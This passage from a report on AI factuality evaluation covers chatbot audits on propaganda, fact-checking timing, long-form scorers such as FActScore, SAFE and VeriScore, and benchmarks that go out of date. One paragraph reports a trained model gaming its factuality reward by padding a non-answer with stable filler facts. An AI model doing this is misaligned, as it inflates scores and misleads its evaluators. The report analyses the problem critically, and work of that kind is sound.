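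Alyukov and colleagues criticise a different NewsGuard report, from March 2025, which found that chatbots repeated claims from the Kremlin-linked network 33% of the time. They object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its scoring rules, used obscure prompts meant to get past safety filters, and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, only 5% of answers supported a false claim. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) describes an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot also rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested.

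In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends its leading and hostile prompts by arguing that real users include people with an agenda. It also argues that results improve in later retests because fact-checkers have published corrections by then. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, weeks after the NewsGuard report, so such corrections could explain part of the gap. They also used only 13 prompts.

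### Chatbots compared with search engines

Chatbots did much better in a test that the US public radio network NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026 (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The team took 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot corrected the premise. The false premises described earlier may have been harder because Suzgun and colleagues had invented them and no fact-checker had written about them.

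On average the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to correct the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion.

NPR compared chatbots with search engines by counting only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the story at all, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often. The rule was lenient toward search engines, since one good link was enough for a page to pass even if a user might have clicked on a bad one.

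The AI summaries that appear above search results debunked most of the stories, but they did so less often than the chatbots and failed completely more often than the links. Google's summaries were usually right. Most of Bing's were wrong, although Bing showed a summary for at most 14 of the 30 questions. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many "failed" responses still gave useful context and links.

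These results don't show how much, if at all, chatbots improved after August 2025, because NPR left out the prompts that imitate a propagandist, and some of its stories were seven months old, which gave fact-checkers time to respond. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. That situation is more common in the first hours of a story than months later.

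### Before and after a fact check

From February 2026, reporters at the charity Full Fact put questions to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing a fact check and again afterwards, to see how a reliable new page affected the answers. Its analysis, published that August, lists 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before the relevant fact check was published and six after. It doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

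In one of the best cases, three models that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real all gave the right answer once a fact check was online. For a fake image of Earth attributed to the Artemis II mission, Grok and one Gemini model used the fact check to correct their answers, but two other Gemini models did not.

Four models mistook a video of the September 2025 "Unite the Kingdom" march for footage of the May 2026 march. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the mistake after Full Fact published its correction.

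A fact check can correct one claim and still leave the model wrong about background facts. Grok falsely claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had accused the UK of losing its "moral compass". After a fact check, it withdrew the claim but added that Mamdani was not the mayor. He had taken office on 1 January 2026, so this error probably came from the model's outdated memory.

OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used their developer services instead of the ordinary chatbots. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the corrections were already online, so the retest doesn't show what a user would have read on the first day.

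### Declining or answering

One can compare a policy of declining to discuss unsettled news with a policy of answering by giving a correct answer a value of 1, a refusal 0 and a false answer −c, where c is the harm it does. The August audits then give an average value of

0.51 − 0.18c in 2024 and 0.65 − 0.35c in 2025.

The two scores are equal when c, the harm of repeating a falsehood relative to the good of debunking one, is about 0.82. If the harm is at least as large as the good, the more cautious chatbots of August 2024 score higher. But with the July figures, the scores are 0.41 − 0.30c for the earlier chatbots and 0.75 − 0.20c for the later ones, so the later chatbots score higher whatever the value of c. The audits therefore don't settle which policy is better. The value of c also varies, since a false report that a flood warning has ended can do more damage than a false report of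 a resignation.

A chatbot can also describe how uncertain the news is. Suppose a careless source reports that a leader has left office, and the probability that the leader has left is 16%. The chatbot could answer that the leader was still in office according to a reliable page from last week, and that one site has reported a resignation which no other outlet has confirmed. This gives the user the dates and some idea of which source to trust.

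The order of information in an answer matters. One question in NPR's test was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI began its answer by attributing the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunking, and Wack doubted that a caveat so far down would help readers much.

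NewsGuard and NPR used claims that fact-checkers had already shown to be false, so a firm denial was always the right answer. But in the first hours of a real event, perhaps nobody knows yet whether a report is true. A chatbot that confidently denied every unconfirmed resignation would eventually deny a real one.

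## How does long-form fact scoring treat a fact that has changed?

Many of the tests described so far accept one short answer to each question, but a chatbot's reply can contain dozens of facts. In the EBU and BBC study, journalists graded such replies by hand. For routine testing, researchers use software that splits an answer into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. A language model then checks each claim against a reference source, such as Wikipedia or Google results. The basic score is the share of claims that the source supports. If the source is old, the score can count a correct claim as unsupported or an outdated claim as supported.

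### FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, tested models on biographies. The automated version of their method has five steps:

1. Ask the model under test for a biography of someone who has a Wikipedia article.
2. Have a second language model split each sentence into atomic claims.
3. For each claim, retrieve five passages from that person's article.
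4. Show a judging model the passages and the claim, followed by "True or False?"
5. Divide the number of supported claims, S, by the total number of claims, N.

The result is the answer's precision,

P = S/N.

A model's FActScore is its average precision over the biographies it writes. The average excludes people for whom the model abstains.

Min and colleagues classify a claim as supported or unsupported by a given source, rather than as true or false. Their copy of Wikipedia dates from 1 April 2023, when Andy Burnham was mayor of Greater Manchester. If a biography is checked against that copy, the claim that he is mayor counts as supported, and the claim that he is prime minister counts as unsupported.

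Before automating the method, the team had people check biographies of 183 subjects by hand. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. For each model, at least one version of the software came within two percentage points of the human score, but no single version did so for all three. One version was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for Perplexity. A total score can also be accurate when many individual verdicts are wrong, because false acceptances and false rejections cancel out.

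The choice of judging model greatly changes the scores. GPT-4's biographies scored 73.1% and 59.9% with the two versions Min and colleagues recommend. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rescored the same text with freely available models and got 50.1%. Across ten models, though, the new scores correlated with the originals at over 0.99. FActScore therefore seems much better at ranking models than at measuring what share of their claims is right.

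The instructions for the human raters covered one kind of changed fact. If a biography said that Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Burton divorced, raters had to mark the claim as unsupported unless a later sentence made clear that the couple remarried. The automated judge gets no such instruction and could reasonably answer "True", since the divorce did happen.

### SAFE checks claims with Google

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, extended the idea beyond biographies. They had GPT-4 write LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, including medicine and mathematics. Half ask about concepts and half about objects, such as particular people, places or events. To score the answers they built SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which works as follows:

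1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name.
3. Drop claims that are irrelevant to the prompt.
4. Send Google up to five queries per claim, each written in light of the earlier results.
5. Have a language model decide whether the results support the claim.

Wei and colleagues validated SAFE on about 16,000 human-labelled claims from the FActScore biographies. It agreed with the human label 72% of the time. The team then researched 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE correct in 76 and the human raters correct in 19. The raters were at a disadvantage because they had been told to judge by Wikipedia alone, while SAFE could search the whole web.

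In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), three raters with full internet access checked 786 claims from biographies. SAFE agreed with their majority verdict 84.5% of the time and FActScore 70.0%, a gap the paper attributes mainly to Wikipedia's limited coverage. The paper's own method, which sends one query per claim, agreed 89.3% of the time. More searching doesn't necessarily help, since SAFE's queries often returned duplicate results and the extra results could distract the judge.

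Agreement with human annotators is an imperfect standard. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used pairs of LongFact answers where the more factual answer was known. AI annotators with a fact-checking tool picked that answer more often than human annotators did, perhaps because people get tired or run out of time.

Both checks of SAFE on individual claims used biographies, and neither gives separate results for facts that had recently changed. For changing facts, this choice of subject matter is the larger gap in SAFE's validation, because SAFE might do better or worse on a revised drug guideline than on an actor's date of birth.

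### VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims

In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object that FActScore and SAFE extract everything, including opinions and comparisons that no source could confirm. One answer in their study likened a plant pigment to a superhero's cape, and SAFE turned this into a claim to check. SAFE's relevance filter also removed 11% of the claims in five texts, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

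VeriScore extracts only claims about a single event or state that outside evidence could confirm. The extraction model also receives the neighbouring sentences, so it can fill in names without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore then uses each claim as a single Google query, and a judging model checks the claim against the title, snippet and link of up to ten results. Three raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's 93% of the time.

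The extraction prompt also calls for any time information a claim needs. A claim about who is prime minister stays true after that person leaves office if it includes a date, but the software can keep a date only if the answer gives one. One of the prompt's examples of a verifiable state, that something "has existed for 161 years", is true for only one year.

Precision alone rewards short answers, since a model that makes one safe claim scores 100%. SAFE and VeriScore therefore add recall up to K claims, where K is the number of supported claims a user is assumed to want:

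R_K = min(S/K, 1).

They combine the two with the F1 formula introduced earlier, and call the result F1@K:

F1@K = 2·P·R_K / (P + R_K),

or 0 if no claim is supported. In VeriScore, K is the median number of claims extracted from the answers of all the models tested on that kind of prompt.

### Ten claims about the Riemann hypothesis

Suppose a user asks about the Riemann hypothesis in December 2026, and a model with a June 2026 cutoff answers from memory. After splitting, its answer contains ten claims:

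1. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859.
2. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function.
3. It places every nontrivial zero on one vertical line.
4. The function's trivial zeros are the negative even numbers.
5. The hypothesis has consequences for the distribution of prime numbers.
6. David Hilbert included it in his list of problems in 1900.
7. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros are on the line.
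8. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for a proof in 2000.
9. Nobody has proved the hypothesis.
10. The standard limit on the error in estimating the number of primes depends on an unproved assumption.

The first eight claims are stable. The proof released on 20 November made the last two stale, but a fact score gives them zero, just as it would if the model had hallucinated them.

The table compares this answer with two others. A cautious answer leaves out the last two claims. A current one replaces them with the news that the hypothesis has been proved and that the limit on the error no longer depends on an assumption. The table shows each answer's score at K = 10 against a snapshot from October 2026 and against fully current sources.

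| Answer | Precision, old snapshot | F1@10, old snapshot | Precision, current sources | F1@10, current sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outdated | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cautious | 1.0 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| Current | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The cautious answer makes eight claims, all supported by either source, so its precision is 1, its recall is 8/10, and its F1@10 is 2 × 1 × 0.8 / 1.8, or 0.89. With the old snapshot, the outdated answer scores 1 and the best answer comes last. With the other source, these two answers swap ranks.

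The ranking also depends on K. If K were 8, the cautious answer would have perfect recall and score 1.0 on current sources, the same as the answer that reports the proof, so leaving out the most important recent development would not lower the score. Researchers don't all set K the same way. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore as its main measure, sets K to the median number of supported claims instead of all extracted claims.

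Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, set K to 100 and print a different formula for recall, which uses the total number of claims, N, instead of S. Under that formula, the outdated answer in the example would have perfect recall despite its two unsupported claims, and its F1@10 on current sources would rise to 0.89, the same as the cautious answer's.

A high K can penalise brief answers. Song and colleagues tested VeriScore on FreshQA, a set of short questions that includes some about fast-changing facts, with K set to 4. GPT-4o averaged 3.4 claims per answer, with 74.7% supported. Claude 3 Haiku scored higher, averaging 5.5 claims with 72.7% supported. A user asking who the prime minister is needs only one claim, provided it is current.

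### When old and new pages both turn up

FActScore's definition rests on three assumptions:

- Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim.
- Every claim is equally important.
- Pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they satisfy these conditions reasonably well, but they still found conflicts. For example, Wikipedia gave both 2008 and 2009 as the year the Australian politician Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See. Changes produce more such conflicts, since an editor may update a politician's article on the day of an appointment but not update the list of office-holders until later. FActScore reduces this risk by retrieving passages only from the subject's own article.

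The paper suggests applying FActScore to recent events, with a collection of news articles as the source. But such a collection is almost bound to break the third assumption, that the source does not contradict itself, because it keeps stories from both before and after a change. Min and colleagues do warn against using the method with sources that frequently conflict.

VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if some search result supports every part of it and none contradicts any part. If one result supports part of a claim and another contradicts it, VeriScore labels the claim inconclusive and scores it as unsupported.

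The rule penalises both versions of a changed fact. Suppose a search on the Riemann hypothesis returns pages from before and after the proof. The old pages contradict "the hypothesis has been proved", and the new pages contradict "nobody has proved the hypothesis". Under a strict reading of the rule, the current and outdated answers would both score 0.8, while the cautious answer would score 0.89.

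Such conflicts affected only 7 of the 320 claims that Song and colleagues had people check. Their prompts covered many subjects, most of them stable, so the proportion should be higher for facts that have just changed. An automatic judge may also apply the rule loosely and favor the page that looks newer, but it has little evidence of which page is newer, because VeriScore doesn't supply publication dates separately and a snippet may not include one.

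Live search can also return only old pages, which makes it no better than an old snapshot. This is unlikely for the Riemann hypothesis, since the proof made news around the world. It is more likely for a revised guideline on a rare tumour, because the superseded version may have years of links and citations while the new one has almost none.

### An outdated dose costs no more than a trivial date

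FActScore's second assumption is that every claim has the same weight, and SAFE and VeriScore also weight claims equally. Suppose an answer about a drug contains 40 claims, about as many as Perplexity's average biography, and the only error is a dose that doctors no longer consider safe. Its precision is 39/40, or 97.5%. It would score the same if the dose were right and the year of the drug's approval were wrong, so a reader couldn't tell from the score alone which answer was dangerous.

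The penalty also depends on how the software splits the text into claims. In the Riemann example, one event made both claims 9 and 10 out of date, so the answer lost two marks. Trivial claims, by contrast, dilute an error. From one passage about Napoleon's house on Saint Helena, SAFE extracted separate claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

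A model can exploit this by padding its answers. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward based mainly on the share of supported claims. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. The reply scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. Such padding tends to consist of facts that never change, so it would also make an outdated claim count for less in the score.

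Checking an answer's claims one by one can't reveal what the answer leaves out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judging models a reference text and an answer that covered only half of it. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer into claims, and 87% when it split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the answer. The second method would show that the cautious answer about the Riemann hypothesis omits the proof, if the reference included the proof. It is also very strict. In a small sample that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser idea of completeness, splitting the answer did better than a general rubric, although it had done worse in the earlier test.

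### The judging model has a memory of its own

A judge is also a language model with a training cutoff, so its memory can conflict with its context, as with the chatbots described earlier. If it was trained before November 2026, its memory will support the claim "nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis" before it reads any evidence.

Min and colleagues report that their judge marked the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian as supported even after retrieval, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. They attribute this error to an association between the name and the nationality. Zhang cites two more recent studies on the same problem. One found that supplied evidence does not automatically override what a model learned in training, and the other found that judges can fail when the reference conflicts with what they learned.

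A judge's memory probably matters most when the retrieved text doesn't settle the question. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by their ChatGPT-based judge and found that in 70% the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. In another 17%, the right passage was there but other passages distracted the judge. When a claim is outdated and the retrieved text doesn't settle it, a judge that falls back on memory will tend to accept the claim.

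Newer judge models have more knowledge, but it also goes out of date. *Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, runs VeriScore with GPT-5, whose knowledge cutoff was by then well over a year old. A judge from the same generation as the model under test may contain the same outdated information, which would make outdated answers the hardest errors for it to catch.

### Do LongFact's prompts test change at all?

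If many LongFact answers depended on recent facts, scores should fall sharply when an old source replaces live search. To save money in a project to train models to be more factual, Huang and Chen replaced Google in a SAFE-style checker with a copy of Wikipedia from 20 December 2021. They report that the change had "very little impact" in preliminary experiments. Their checker's count of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, and its count of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82.

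The instructions for generating the prompts may explain this. Following LongFact's procedure, Huang and Chen told GPT-4 to ask a general question about a specific, niche object, not about a particular aspect such as its history or significance. A model can answer such a question at length without mentioning anything recent. Asked about an old bridge, for example, it can give the length, architect and opening date. The instructions didn't require questions about current facts, such as who holds an office or what the latest treatment is.

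The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, though. Longer answers contain more supported claims whichever source is used, which alone would produce a high correlation. The correlation would also stay high if the old source rejected a few more claims in every answer. Huang and Chen don't report how many individual verdicts changed, and those changes could include most of the verdicts on recent facts.

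In a second test, Amatya and colleagues scored the model that Huang and Chen had released and the model it was built from, using both web search and a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021. The released model led in F1@100 by 2.7 points with web search (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.2) and by 3.1 points with Wikipedia, so the two leads are indistinguishable. By late 2026 the Wikipedia copy was almost five years old. If recent facts had mattered much to the comparison, one might expect a larger difference, although both models date from 2024 and would miss the same later events.

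LongFact probably tests mostly knowledge of stable facts. If so, its scores stay valid for longer, but a high score is little evidence that a model is up to date. Direct evidence would require labelling the claims in LongFact answers by whether the facts had changed, then checking those claims against old and new sources and comparing the verdicts.

An old source could do more harm in training than in testing. Huang and Chen counted a sentence as a good example only if the 2021 copy of Wikipedia supported every claim in it. A correct sentence about an event in 2023 would usually fail, and training would then discourage the model from writing such sentences. The effect was probably small because the prompts rarely touched on recent events, but it would be larger if someone used the same method on news or medicine.

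### How reliable are the scores?

In an October 2026 study, Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods for making models more factual, and none of the published results held up in full. When they trained the same base model with all five methods and scored it with VeriScore, scoring choices often affected the results more than the training did.

| Change in the scoring | Effect |
| --- | --- |
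| Extract claims from the same answers a second time | Identical list of claims for fewer than half of the answers |
| Use the value of K from a different group of models | F1@K moves by more than 0.1 |
| Count only claims relevant to the prompt | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions |
| Check biographies against Wikipedia from 2023 instead of the web | Precision falls by about 20 points, and the ranking of the methods changes |

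The last two rows exclude a model that answered in only a word or two. The 20-point fall seems to contradict Huang and Chen's finding that the source hardly matters, but they searched 33 million passages from all of Wikipedia, while Amatya and colleagues looked only at the article about each biography's subject. That article supported just two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Many of the missing details had probably never been in the article, so the 20-point fall doesn't measure the effect of three years of change.

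LongFact scores also depend on when the prompts were written. Amatya and colleagues used a version of LongFact regenerated in 2026, and an unchanged model's scores shifted by about 19 points from the 2024 version. A developer who compares a new model's score with one published two years earlier could easily mistake a difference in the questions for a difference in the models.

Two of the researchers then labelled 300 claims by hand, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where their labels matched, they agreed with VeriScore on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. VeriScore therefore probably underestimates precision. It gave the untrained base model a precision of 35% on biographies. If the audit's rates applied to all of that model's claims, the true figure would be around 57%, though this is a rough estimate because the 300 claims were not a random sample.

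The 97% is less reassuring for changed facts because the two annotators had to judge by the retrieved evidence alone, without using their own knowledge or searching further. If all ten results for a claim were out of date, the annotators would, under these rules, correctly label a stale claim as supported, and the audit would record a success. Where results conflicted, they were told to answer that they couldn't tell, which the study counted as unsupported. The audit therefore shows that when VeriScore accepts a claim, the search results usually support it, but not that those results were current.

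A true claim with no retrieved support also gets the same label as a false one. This may especially affect new facts, because fewer pages report them. An answer that includes last week's discovery could lose marks just because the search engine does not yet return pages that report it.

### Are the tests still in use?

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the testing and safety document it published with the model in August 2025, included results on prompts from LongFact and FActScore, with and without web browsing. It is unclear whether the leading laboratories' system cards from late 2026 still include these tests. A developer can also keep the prompts but replace the scoring software, so readers can't tell from a test's name alone which reference source or judge the developer used.

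Researchers still use long-form fact scores. Besides *Only Say What You Know*, three of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues examined used FActScore, SAFE or VeriScore to evaluate long answers, and some also used such scores to decide which answers to reward in training. Amatya and colleagues recommend that future studies use the same evaluation and report how many claims each model makes and how often it abstains. Their own records include the dates of their evaluations, which a reader would need to tell whether a rejected claim was wrong or just newer than the evidence.

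## How do factuality tests go out of date, and how can timeliness be measured?

The gold answers in a short-answer test can go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how outdated five popular tests had become. They had a language model pick out the time-sensitive questions, searched the web for the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025, and asked eight models the questions.

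### Three measures of an ageing test

For each question, let g be the gold answer, w the current answer found on the web, and m the model's answer. With N time-sensitive questions in a test, the measures are:

- Dataset Drift Score: D = (number of questions with g ≠ w) / N
- Evaluation Misleading Rate: E = (number with m = w but m ≠ g) / N
- Temporal Alignment Gap: T = (number with m = w) / N − (number with m = g) / N

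D is the share of the test's gold answers that are out of date. E is how often a model gives the current answer but is marked wrong. T is positive if the model's answers match current facts more often than they match the gold answers.

SelfAware, a test released in 2023, includes a question about which country has the most people. Its gold answer is China, but India overtook China at about the time the test came out. The question adds one to the count for D whatever a model answers, while the other two measures depend on the model's answer.

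| Model's answer | Mark under the test | Counts towards E? | Effect on the count for T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | Wrong | Yes | +1 |
| China | Right | No | −1 |
| Indonesia | Wrong | No | 0 |

Scoring against the old gold answer wrongly penalizes the model that answers "India" and gives an undeserved mark to the model that answers "China". The share of undeserved marks isn't among the three measures, but it equals E − T.

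These are the published results. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates among the eight models.

| Test | Time-sensitive share of questions | Drift (D) | Current answer marked wrong (E) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9% to 20% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8% to 17% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 10% to 24% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8% to 23% |
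| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 11% to 22% |

The highest and lowest drift scores, 63.8% and 24.2%, are doubtful. A model can't match both the gold answer and the current answer when they differ. If they differed on 63.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, a model's rates of agreement with the gold and current answers could add up to at most 2 × 36.2% + 63.8%, or 136.2%. GPT-4o mini's published rates add up to 151.1%. Both drift scores may be copying errors, because 63.8% is also Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against current facts on BoolQ, and 24.2% is its accuracy on Natural Questions.

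The other results give a rough estimate of D to use instead. The gold and current answers must differ wherever a model matches only one of them, so D is at least E + (E − T). For GPT-4o mini, this lower bound is 35% on Natural Questions and 30% on BoolQ. The true drift is therefore probably still high, at around 30–40% on all five tests.

Some of that drift doesn't come from changes in the facts. Human checkers found the search software's answers accurate for 89.5% of a sample of 105 questions. A wrong search result can make a correct gold answer look outdated, and a real change can be missed if the search returns an old web page. D also counts gold answers that were wrong from the start.

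### How much does an old answer key change the results?

For a whole test, the effect depends on how many of its questions are time-sensitive. If M is the total number of questions, switching to the current answers changes a model's score by

T × N/M.

For GPT-4o mini that is about 0.2 percentage points on TriviaQA but 3.1 on TruthfulQA.

Rankings can change more on the time-sensitive questions, of which TruthfulQA has 160. Qwen2.5-14B got 64 right when scored against the benchmark's gold answers, and GPT-4o mini got 57. GPT-4o mini got 82 right when scored against current answers, and Qwen got 65. Qwen's seven-question lead on the gold answers could be luck, but anyone who relied on it to choose between the two for questions about the present would have picked the wrong model.

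None of the models tested is recent, and all are small except possibly GPT-4o mini, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. Larger Qwen models agreed with current facts more than smaller ones did. Outdated gold answers might therefore cause larger models to be wrongly marked down more often, though Jiang and colleagues didn't test any leading models.

BoolQ can also supply a passage with each question, and many of these passages are as old as the gold answers. Adding the passages changed GPT-4o mini's alignment gap from +4.4 points to −14.9. The passages moved the model back towards the outdated answers, which the test marked as correct.

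### SimpleQA leaves changing facts out

OpenAI's SimpleQA avoids going out of date by excluding questions whose answers change. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the test's 4,326 short questions, whose reference answers "should not change over time". A question about a character's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, for example, had to name the season. Question writers couldn't add "as of 2023" instead, because the team thought this would make the test contrived. Every question also had to be answerable as of 31 December 2023. A second person then answered each question and judged whether the answer would stay the same, and the team dropped questions that failed this check.

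The rule means that nobody has to update the answers, and a score from 2024 can be compared with one from 2026. But it also excludes questions whose answers change, such as "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" A model whose training data stopped at the end of 2023 could therefore score 100% and still give Rishi Sunak as the current prime minister.

People often quote SimpleQA scores as a measure of factuality in general. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, call the original an "industry standard". Their version, from Google, keeps 1,000 of the questions, corrects some of the answers and tests models without search. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) lists "static" among its five main features. A high score on any of these tests shows that a model remembers obscure, settled facts, such as the day an album was certified gold, but is no evidence that the model's knowledge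 is current.

### RealTime QA and FreshQA

Two earlier projects tried to keep a test current, one by replacing the questions and the other by updating the answers.

*RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) replaced its questions every Saturday with about 30 multiple-choice questions from the news quizzes of CNN, *USA Today* and *The Week*. Developers had until the next set appeared to submit their systems' answers. They could test a system on an old set later, but for a fair comparison the system could use only data available during that set's submission period, which is hard to guarantee with live web search.

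Weekly updates are also hard to keep up. According to *NeoQA* (2025), the RealTime QA dataset runs from June 2022 to 12 January 2024, and *NeoQA* had to collect 660 later questions from archived web pages. Stanford AIMS's *RealTime QA* page now lists the test as saturated, which usually means that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

FreshQA keeps the same questions and updates their answers. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) wrote 600 questions in four equal groups: those about facts that never change, those about facts that change over several years, those about facts that change within about a year, and those with false premises. They left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week and gave each remaining question a date for its next review. A question can move between groups. "How long has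 Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023, but would become a question about a changing fact if he remarried.

FreshQA, the test introduced in *FreshLLMs*, is updated "weekly or upon request", according to its page, which also keeps the older versions. A copy of the page saved by Ecosyste.ms in May 2025 lists dozens of dated releases, but none between 18 December 2024 and 3 February 2025. Two FreshQA scores are comparable only if they come from the same version or if someone regrades the older answers.

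Regrading works for a closed-book model but not for one that searches. A chatbot tested today against the answers from October 2024 may find a newer fact and be marked wrong. Hu and colleagues, who drew on FreshQA for TREK, told models to answer as of a given year and told the grading model not to replace the gold answers with newer facts. This makes the scores repeatable, but it partly changes the task from finding the current answer to finding a past one.

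### Even a test of changing facts goes stale

TREK's published scores use the original gold answers, including some that Hu and colleagues later found to be wrong. Changes in the world caused 86% of these annotation errors. The answer had changed in 76% of the errors, and the listed web page no longer supported the answer in another 10%.

Faults in the test may account for over half of the combined failures recorded for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on fast-changing facts. Their scores imply 43 and 51 wrong answers, but the analysis described earlier included only 18 and 26 failures. The missing 25 for each model seem to be cases in which the gold answer or the grading was wrong. If so, both models' true accuracy is probably higher than published, though a model can also be wrong when the gold answer is.

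### How newer tests refresh themselves

Since 2025, researchers have automated much of the updating.

*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write about 2,000 questions from the previous 24 hours of news. One day's set of 2,350 questions cost $4.21 to write and check. Human readers judged 92% of a sample to be clear and unambiguous. As with the BBC questions described earlier, some were about old facts, and one rejected question asked when the boxer George Foreman was born. Because anyone can generate a set at any time, each set has a signature recording the date, the model that wrote it, the settings and a random code. Scores are comparable only if the signatures match.

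*LiveSearchBench* (2025) compares two snapshots of Wikidata and turns the facts that were added or changed into questions. A database query checks that each question has only one answer.

Other tests keep the same questions but recalculate the answers. In *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026), each question comes with a program that opens a website and reads the answer each time the test runs. A question about "tomorrow" therefore gets a different gold answer each day. The program could fail, however, if the website changes its layout.

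*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to finance, using a professional data service instead of web pages. A daily job recalculates every answer and saves it with the date. Between 14 and 16 September 2026, 76 of 109 gold answers (70%) changed at least once. Copying the previous day's gold answers gave the wrong answer to 66 questions the first time and 68 the next, so a model can't do well by memorising a leaked answer key. The best of six models with web search, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 76.7%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 74.5%.

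| Test | What changes | Who or what updates it | Cost in comparability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RealTime QA | Questions | People, weekly | Each week's questions may be harder or easier |
| OKBench | Questions | A language model, on demand | Scores compare only within one generated set |
| LiveSearchBench | Questions | Software comparing Wikidata snapshots | Each pair of snapshots gives different questions |
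| FreshQA | Answers | People, roughly weekly | Scores compare only within one dated version |
| LiveSearch | Answers | Programs, daily | Scores compare only for the same questions and date |

When a test's questions change, a higher score may only mean that the new questions are easier. Keeping the questions fixed lets researchers follow individual facts. Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same 85 questions on 14 and 16 September, and it got 57 right each time. However, it got 11 questions right only on the first date and 11 others right only on the second. Six of the 11 questions it newly got wrong had the same gold answer on both dates, so some of the change was ordinary variation between runs.

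LiveSearch shows that tests need to define "current" precisely. For a Hong Kong share that hadn't traded that day, the test treated the last session with any trades as the "latest", but models reported the zero volume shown on public websites. Outside researchers can't freely use the data service, so they have to rely on the saved answers.

The reference answer can also change because auditors find that it was wrong. *DeepFact* (2026), a test of factual claims in long research reports, allows auditors to revise its verdicts. Such a test should record corrections separately from real changes in the facts. Otherwise, a model that matched a mistaken verdict, and so was never right, could be counted as out of date along with models that repeat a superseded fact.

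### What a direct measure of timeliness needs

Most of these tests still produce a single accuracy figure, which does not separate outdated answers from invented ones. Full Fact grades timeliness separately, but for only 22 questions. A direct measure of timeliness would need three things.

First, the test should store each gold answer, A(q, t) in the earlier notation, together with t, the date somebody last checked it. If the answer changes before the model is tested, the grader can then update it or drop the question.

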